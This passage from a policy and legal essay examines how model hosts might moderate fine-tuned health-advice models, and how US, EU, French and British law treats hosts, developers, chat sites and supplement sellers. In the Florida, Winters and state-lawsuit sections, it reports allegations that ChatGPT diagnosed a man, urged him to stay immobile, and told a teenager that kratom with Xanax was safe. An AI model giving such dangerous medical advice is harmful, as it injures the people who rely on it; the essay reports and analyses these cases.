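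New base models can also restore the supply. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes a sharp rise in deepfake models on both sites in August 2024, when Flux, a better image model, came out. Hosts that remove derivatives one at a time may therefore fall behind whenever a company releases a stronger base. A builder with a good corpus could likewise fine-tune the new base into a health advisor within days.

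Removal would probably be less effective against health advisors than it was against deepfake models. Each deepfake model imitates one person, so a user who wants a particular model may find that nobody saved it. A single surviving copy of a health advisor is enough, because the same model answers every question. If Hugging Face deleted the Consumer Wellness Center's page, the copy uploaded by etemiz would remain until Hugging Face deleted it too. Lambert and Brand note that open models also reach users through other hosts, such as ModelScope.

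A host can block exact copies by comparing hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. 404 Media used hashes to identify the models that had moved from Civitai. But compressing a model again changes its hash, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted 8,164 compressed copies and 3,471 originals among the uncensored models it covered. Hosts would therefore also have to track each model's lineage, and repeat the behavioural test when an uploader has hidden the lineage.

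Removing a model would make it harder for independent researchers to test, while people who have already downloaded it would keep their copies. Hugging Face could instead close the public page and give the file to researchers on request, but its staff decided they could not enforce that restriction for GPT-4chan.

### The free-expression objection

Hugging Face is the main place to publish an open model, and few of its moderators are likely to be doctors. Critics of moderation can fairly ask why the company should decide which medical opinions people may hear, especially after the dispute over ME/CFS. The Xi Jinping case shows that a vague rule can get political satire removed. A broad ban on harmful medical content would give governments and drug companies another way to press for removals. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that open development "decentralizes power",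 but acknowledges that openness gives less control over risk.

A host can stop promoting a model without banning it. Hugging Face decides which models to rank as trending and which to run on its own hardware. If it declines to do either, the builder can still publish the file and users can still download it. This is a good argument for limiting a model's place in search rankings and demonstrations, where the company actively helps it reach people. It is a weaker argument for access gates, which can deter people who have already chosen the model, and it doesn't justify removal, which requires evidence of severe harm.

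The reply also holds only if the builder knows what has happened. If the host drops a model from search without saying so, the builder may think that nobody is interested, and cannot contest the decision. On a site as dominant as Hugging Face, an unknown patient group that lost its ranking could also lose nearly all of its potential users, while Adams would barely be affected.

Platforms can end up with narrower rules when they consult their users. In 2021 GitHub removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software, and security researchers protested that they needed such code to defend systems. GitHub then drafted a rule against tools that supported active attacks. After public comment, it narrowed the rule to attacks that used GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

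GitHub also asked for comments on *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which would bar projects "designed for" making nonconsensual intimate images or disinformation. The "designed for" wording is meant to protect research. A similar rule for health would miss most sincere builders, who design their models to help people. A rule about the answers a model gives in testing would cover their models without requiring the host to judge anyone's motives.

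### Appeals and outside review

According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face users can challenge the company's decisions by emailing a complaint or going to a certified out-of-court dispute body. Neither route guarantees that anyone with medical knowledge will review the case. Some hosts may be legally required to do more.

GitHub has done more to help users appeal. In 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, then set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest similar claims. Gorwa and Veale found more than 40 cases between June 2021 and September 2023 in which GitHub had offered to connect a developer with legal help before removing anything. A patient group with no money would need similar support to defend an advisor against a complaint from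 a drug company.

Gorwa and Veale also propose standard "evidence packs" for people who report a model. A pack for a health advisor could contain the exact version of the file, the questions and full answers, how often each answer occurred, and the base model's answers to the same questions. It could also list studies that contradict the advisor's claims. A host could then repeat the test instead of trusting the person who complained, and the builder would know what to answer.

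An outside panel could then decide the difficult cases. It would need doctors who know the illness, someone who understands model testing, and at least one patient with no ties to the model's builder. Patients should have a vote because experts resisted their criticisms of the PACE trial for so long. The host could pay the panel but should not choose which cases it hears.

Publishing the decisions would help outsiders detect bias. Hugging Face keeps a public list of removal requests from governments and companies, which had 10 entries in November 2023. Hugging Face redacted part of the request about Xi Jinping and disclosed more only after journalists wrote about Gorwa and Veale's findings. It then said that a rightsholder had made the request.

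Builders need advance notice to defend themselves, but Civitai's announcement prompted its users to start copying. A host could suspend downloads of the most dangerous models during an appeal and give ordinary notice for everything else. The builder could also correct the model and ask for a new test. If the model passed a fresh set of questions, the host should restore the page, even if the builder's opinions about vaccines had not changed.

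## What the law asks of hosts, model makers and advisors

In the United States, France and Britain, someone who sells nothing can usually publish false health advice without breaking the law. The legal risk is much greater for anyone who sells a remedy, claims that their software treats disease, or lets users believe it is a licensed clinician.

Suppose an American non-profit fine-tunes Mistral NeMo on anti-vaccine texts, uploads the model to a US host and runs it as a free public chat site. A mother in Lyon uses the site to ask whether her one-year-old needs the MMR vaccine. She reads in the reply that the vaccine is more dangerous than measles, so she cancels the appointment, and the child catches measles. She might blame Mistral, the non-profit, the host, or a company that sells supplements on the site.

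### Whether Section 230 protects the host

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It normally protects Facebook, for example, when a user posts something defamatory. A model host would argue that it is protected too, since the non-profit created the file.

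No court appears to have decided whether that argument works for model weights. The closest case concerns EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for car software. The US government sued because some of the apps disabled emissions controls, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 (Goldman, 2026, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*). The government had alleged that EZ Lynk worked with one of the apps' creators about two years before the launch and jointly ran a Facebook group with them that helped drivers install the apps. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible.

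A month later, a court in California applied Section 230 to Teleflora, which provides online shops for florists. The plaintiffs alleged that Teleflora supervised and profited from the shops, but not that it created the offending content. A host that only stores and lists the non-profit's model resembles Teleflora, but one whose staff helped to build or promote the advisor would look more like EZ Lynk.

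The host's position is weaker if it also runs the model for visitors, because its own machines then produce the answers. Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers text that a model generates. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises an article by Louis Shaheen, who argues that it does, because the output stems from what users type. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it "almost certainly" did not, and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not claimed the protection in a major lawsuit. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has also suggested that Section 230 would not cover chatbots, according to GZERO Media.

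Lower courts have mostly dealt with narrower questions. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a federal court in California let X keep its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, but found that Meta might lose its protection for using AI to rewrite advertisements. The non-profit is in a worse position than either company because it chose the training texts, altered the model and runs it on its chat site, so it would struggle to attribute the answer to anyone else.

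Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases quickly. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that judges seem more reluctant to apply it to generative AI at the start of a lawsuit. On 10 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* page argues that this removes the law's main benefit, which was dismissing weak cases before they became expensive. A small host might delete a patient group's model to avoid legal fees, even if it would have won in court.

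### Medical opinion as protected speech

Without Section 230, the mother would still have to overcome the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of false speech. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the amendment has no general exception for false statements. Courts have also refused to hold publishers responsible for dangerous books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

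The non-profit would probably describe its chatbot as an interactive book about natural health, but lawyers for injured users prefer to call a chatbot a defective product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that the product argument avoids both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The family of a teenager who killed himself made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

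The product liability argument fits some complaints better than others. A plaintiff could claim a design defect if an advisor stopped telling people with chest pain to go to hospital, but treating an advisor's opposition to vaccination as a defect comes much closer to punishing an opinion.

States have more power over doctors because they license them and because patients rely on doctors, but that power has limits. In 2022 California passed a law that let the state discipline doctors who gave patients Covid-19 misinformation. A judge blocked it within months, and the state repealed it. In 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chiles v. Salazar* that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors had to meet a demanding free-speech test when the state applied it to a counsellor who only talked with her clients.

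### Practising medicine without a licence

All American states forbid unlicensed people to practise medicine, which typically includes diagnosing or prescribing for a particular person. No court appears to have decided whether a company breaks such a law when its chatbot does this.

A lawsuit filed in July 2026 could test the question. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he turned to online research and then to ChatGPT after doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. He alleges that the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, drew up a recovery plan and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. Blood clots in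 his lungs nearly killed him in July 2025, and the complaint states that his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

If Winters wins on this point, the operator of an advisor for people with ME/CFS would have reason to worry. Advice to rest and avoid exertion is common in that community and often sensible, but a chatbot could do serious harm by giving it to someone whose symptoms have another cause. The mother in Lyon has a weaker case because she asked a general question about a vaccine and the chatbot did not diagnose her child.

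California has a narrower rule, AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system whose advertising or replies imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Licensing boards can go to court to stop a violation, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. An advisor called "Dr Green, MD" would probably break the rule, but one called a "wellness coach" probably would not, because that isn't the title of a licensed medical profession. The law doesn't regulate the accuracy of the advice, so the non-profit could comply by changing the chatbot's name without changing its answers about measles.

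These state laws may not last. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was negotiating with Congress in June to block state AI laws in exchange for federal online-safety laws. Congress has been slow to replace the state laws. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills by the end of September.

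### Wellness software and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded wellness software, which FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) describes as software that helps people live healthily and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease.

In January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Digital Health Policy*, interprets the changes as relaxing the rules for low-risk products. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists weight management, relaxation and improving the flow of "qi" among the claims that count as general wellness. An advisor that offers recipes and breathing exercises is therefore outside the FDA's control.

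Vaccine advice is harder to classify. Because vaccines prevent disease, the site cannot easily use the wellness exclusion, but that alone doesn't make it a device. The FDA would still have to show that the non-profit intended the software for a medical purpose, rather than as a source of information and opinion. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that marketing, references to disease and the software's functions can all bring a product under FDA oversight. Promising that the site "finds the right treatment for your cancer" would be much riskier than inviting people to "explore natural health".

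The separate exemption for decision-support software would not help the non-profit, since it covers advice to health professionals, not patients. But the FDA does not appear to have acted against any general-purpose chatbot for answering medical questions.

### Supplements beside the chat window

Suppose a company sells vitamin A capsules next to the chat window, and the advisor tells parents that the capsules prevent measles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects sellers to have competent and reliable scientific evidence before they make a health claim. For a claim about preventing disease, that generally means randomised trials in people. The company would be unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that software wrote the claim, because it chose to sell through the advisor. The First Amendment also offers little defence, because it does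 not protect misleading advertising.

The FTC has already acted against exaggerated claims about AI. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC accused it of never testing whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and an order finalised in 2025 bars it from making that comparison without evidence. A business that advertised its health advisor as better than a doctor could face a similar complaint.

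The FTC may be unable to act against the non-profit itself. Its main powers cover companies that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which usually excludes a genuine charity that gives away a chatbot. A charity that exists largely to bring customers to a related business would have a weaker claim to that exemption.

The FDA regulates the capsules too. Sellers may claim on the label that a supplement supports the immune system, but a product sold to prevent measles is legally a drug and needs approval. Sellers who ignore this can go to prison. In 2023 a federal court in Florida sentenced four members of the Grenon family, who had sold chlorine dioxide as a cure for autism, cancer and Covid-19, to terms ranging from five years to more than twelve. Calling their business a church did not protect them from prosecution. It would be much harder to prosecute anyone over a chatbot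 that recommended chlorine dioxide if nobody was selling it.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

In 2026 state attorneys general began using consumer-protection law against chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) objects to social-media posts that promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare without disclosing that it makes mistakes. The complaint also cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager. ChatGPT had allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax.

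Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, among other harms. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and give medical advice as one example of the resulting harm. California sued in November, and KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes similar accusations about deceptive safety claims. OpenAI told Levy that it has built protections for children and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. None of the cases appears to have produced a ruling on medical advice.

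A state would have trouble making the same case against a company that hosts model weights. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT, designed it, runs it and keeps records of conversations. A host stores a file that somebody else made, usually without promising that it is safe, and cannot see what people ask the model after they download it. Section 230 would probably block a claim based only on the host leaving the file online. A claim that the host had lied about its safety checks could still succeed, because the lie would be the host's own speech.

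The chat site is easier to sue than the host. Florida's consumer-protection law expressly covers non-profits, so the state could sue over false promises about the advisor even where the FTC could not. The state would need a specific false claim, such as an invented test result or an assurance that doctors had checked every answer, rather than the non-profit's sincere opinion of vaccines. A case about autism would be harder, since the non-profit could quote the CDC's revised web page in its defence.

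### What the host owes in France

European law can apply to an American service that is offered to people in the European Union. A French version or a large number of French users could be enough for it to apply, but being accessible from Lyon is not. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, contains the rules for platforms.

A host covered by the DSA must let anyone report illegal content. If a report makes the illegality clear and the host does nothing, the host may lose its protection from liability. It does not have to search all its models for problems. Other EU and national laws define what content is illegal, and in France the claim that MMR causes autism is not illegal merely because it is false. The mother could report the model, but the host could lawfully leave it online.

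The DSA would do more for a French patient group whose model the host had removed. The host must give reasons for removing content or lowering its visibility, so it could not drop a model from search results without notice. Platforms must also offer a free internal appeal and cooperate with certified dispute bodies, unless they have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The American non-profit probably could not use these rights, since they belong to users in the EU.

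Under the DSA, only platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to public health from lawful content. Hugging Face has reported 13 million users worldwide, although the DSA also counts visitors without accounts. The European Commission does not appear to have designated it as a platform of this size. The duties do apply to Facebook, YouTube and X, where influencers could share screenshots of an advisor's answers.

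### Fine-tuners under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models and the systems built with them, but it reduces the paperwork for developers who release a model under a free licence and publish its weights. Mistral, for example, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, but it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because Mistral NeMo came out in 2024, before these rules began to apply, the company has until August 2027 to comply for that model. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

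Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The CWC model shows how high this is. If its corpus contains 40 billion words, that is about 53 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one pass would need:

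6 × 12,000,000,000 weights × 53,000,000,000 tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ operations

That is about a ninth of the fallback threshold, and most community advisors would use far less. Even a builder who exceeded the threshold would need only documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for the modification, none of which requires the model's answers to be true.

Stricter rules for people who build these advisors are harder to justify when few injuries are known. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is so hard to prove that a model caused the harm.

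Since August 2026, the chat site must also make sure visitors know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban probably doesn't cover an advisor that merely argues against vaccines, but it might cover one that made up a story about a dying child to frighten the mother.

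Responsibility is less clear when a host runs the model in a browser demonstration. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found that deciding who must comply with the Act is "not trivial" for image generators on Hugging Face. Before the Act was final, Gorwa and Veale wrote that model hosts "fall through the cracks" of both platform and AI regulation, and that still looks largely right for health advice.

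### Intended purpose, injury and French criminal law

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The regulation excludes software for general wellbeing. Regulators look for the intended purpose in the label, instructions and promotional material. If the non-profit promised to find treatments for visitors' illnesses, it would normally need an outside body to assess the software before offering it in the EU. It could avoid this by describing the same model as a library of natural-health writing, as long as the rest of its marketing matched that description. A small disclaimer would not exempt the software if the marketing prominently promised to treat cancer.

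A medical device that needs this outside assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which imposes duties on data quality, testing and human oversight for such devices. These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to take effect in August 2027, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

The mother might instead seek compensation for a defective product under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers software, but only products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) states that those who deploy modified models are liable under the directive, but these limits make that claim too broad for this case. A later version of the model that helped to sell supplements could lose the exemption.

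She would also have to show that bad advice is a product defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that under the old directive the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive treats software as a product but still excludes mere information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as software or information. French law also allows a claim for ordinary fault, but she would have to prove that the advice caused her decision.

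French criminal law is stricter than American law about advice to people who are already ill. Since May 2024 it has been a crime to use repeated pressure or manoeuvres to make a sick person give up treatment, if the advice presents this as good for their health when it is clearly likely to have particularly serious consequences. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €30,000 fine, or more if the person follows the advice. The law might cover an advisor that kept urging a woman with breast cancer to refuse surgery, although no court appears to have applied it to a chatbot. It does not cover the mother's case, because her child was healthy. France requires measles vaccination for children born since 2018, but that obligation falls on parents.

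French courts can hear a case about an online offence against someone living in France, even if the offender is abroad. They would find it harder to punish an American non-profit with no staff or property in France, because the United States is unlikely to extradite anyone for speech that its constitution protects.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children from specified harms. The government dropped its planned duties on material that is lawful but harmful to adults before Parliament passed the bill. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web may fall outside the Act. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots, but that change would not make mistaken vaccine advice illegal.

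The Act also made it an offence to send a message known to be false, intending to cause harm. People who sincerely believe what they send do not commit this offence. The Act's protections for children cover content that encourages swallowing harmful substances, so a host could have duties over a post recommending chlorine dioxide. The Cancer Act 1939 bans advertisements that offer to treat cancer or give advice on treating it.

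The table shows the position in December 2026. "Lawful" means that giving or hosting false health advice does not by itself break the law.

| Party | United States | EU, with France as the example | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, as developer of the base model | Lawful | Lawful; copyright policy and training summary due by August 2027 | Lawful |
| Non-profit, as uploader of the fine-tuned model | Lawful | Lawful; AI Act duties only after a very large modification | Lawful |
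| Host that only stores the model | Lawful; Section 230 probably applies | Lawful; must handle reports of illegal content | Lawful; must deal with illegal content |
| Operator of the free chat site | Lawful as general opinion; unlawful in California if it implies a medical licence; unsettled if it diagnoses a user | Lawful for the mother's question; possibly criminal if it presses a sick person to give up treatment | Lawful if sincere; unlawful to advertise advice on treating cancer |
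| Company selling a supplement with a false claim to prevent or cure disease | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
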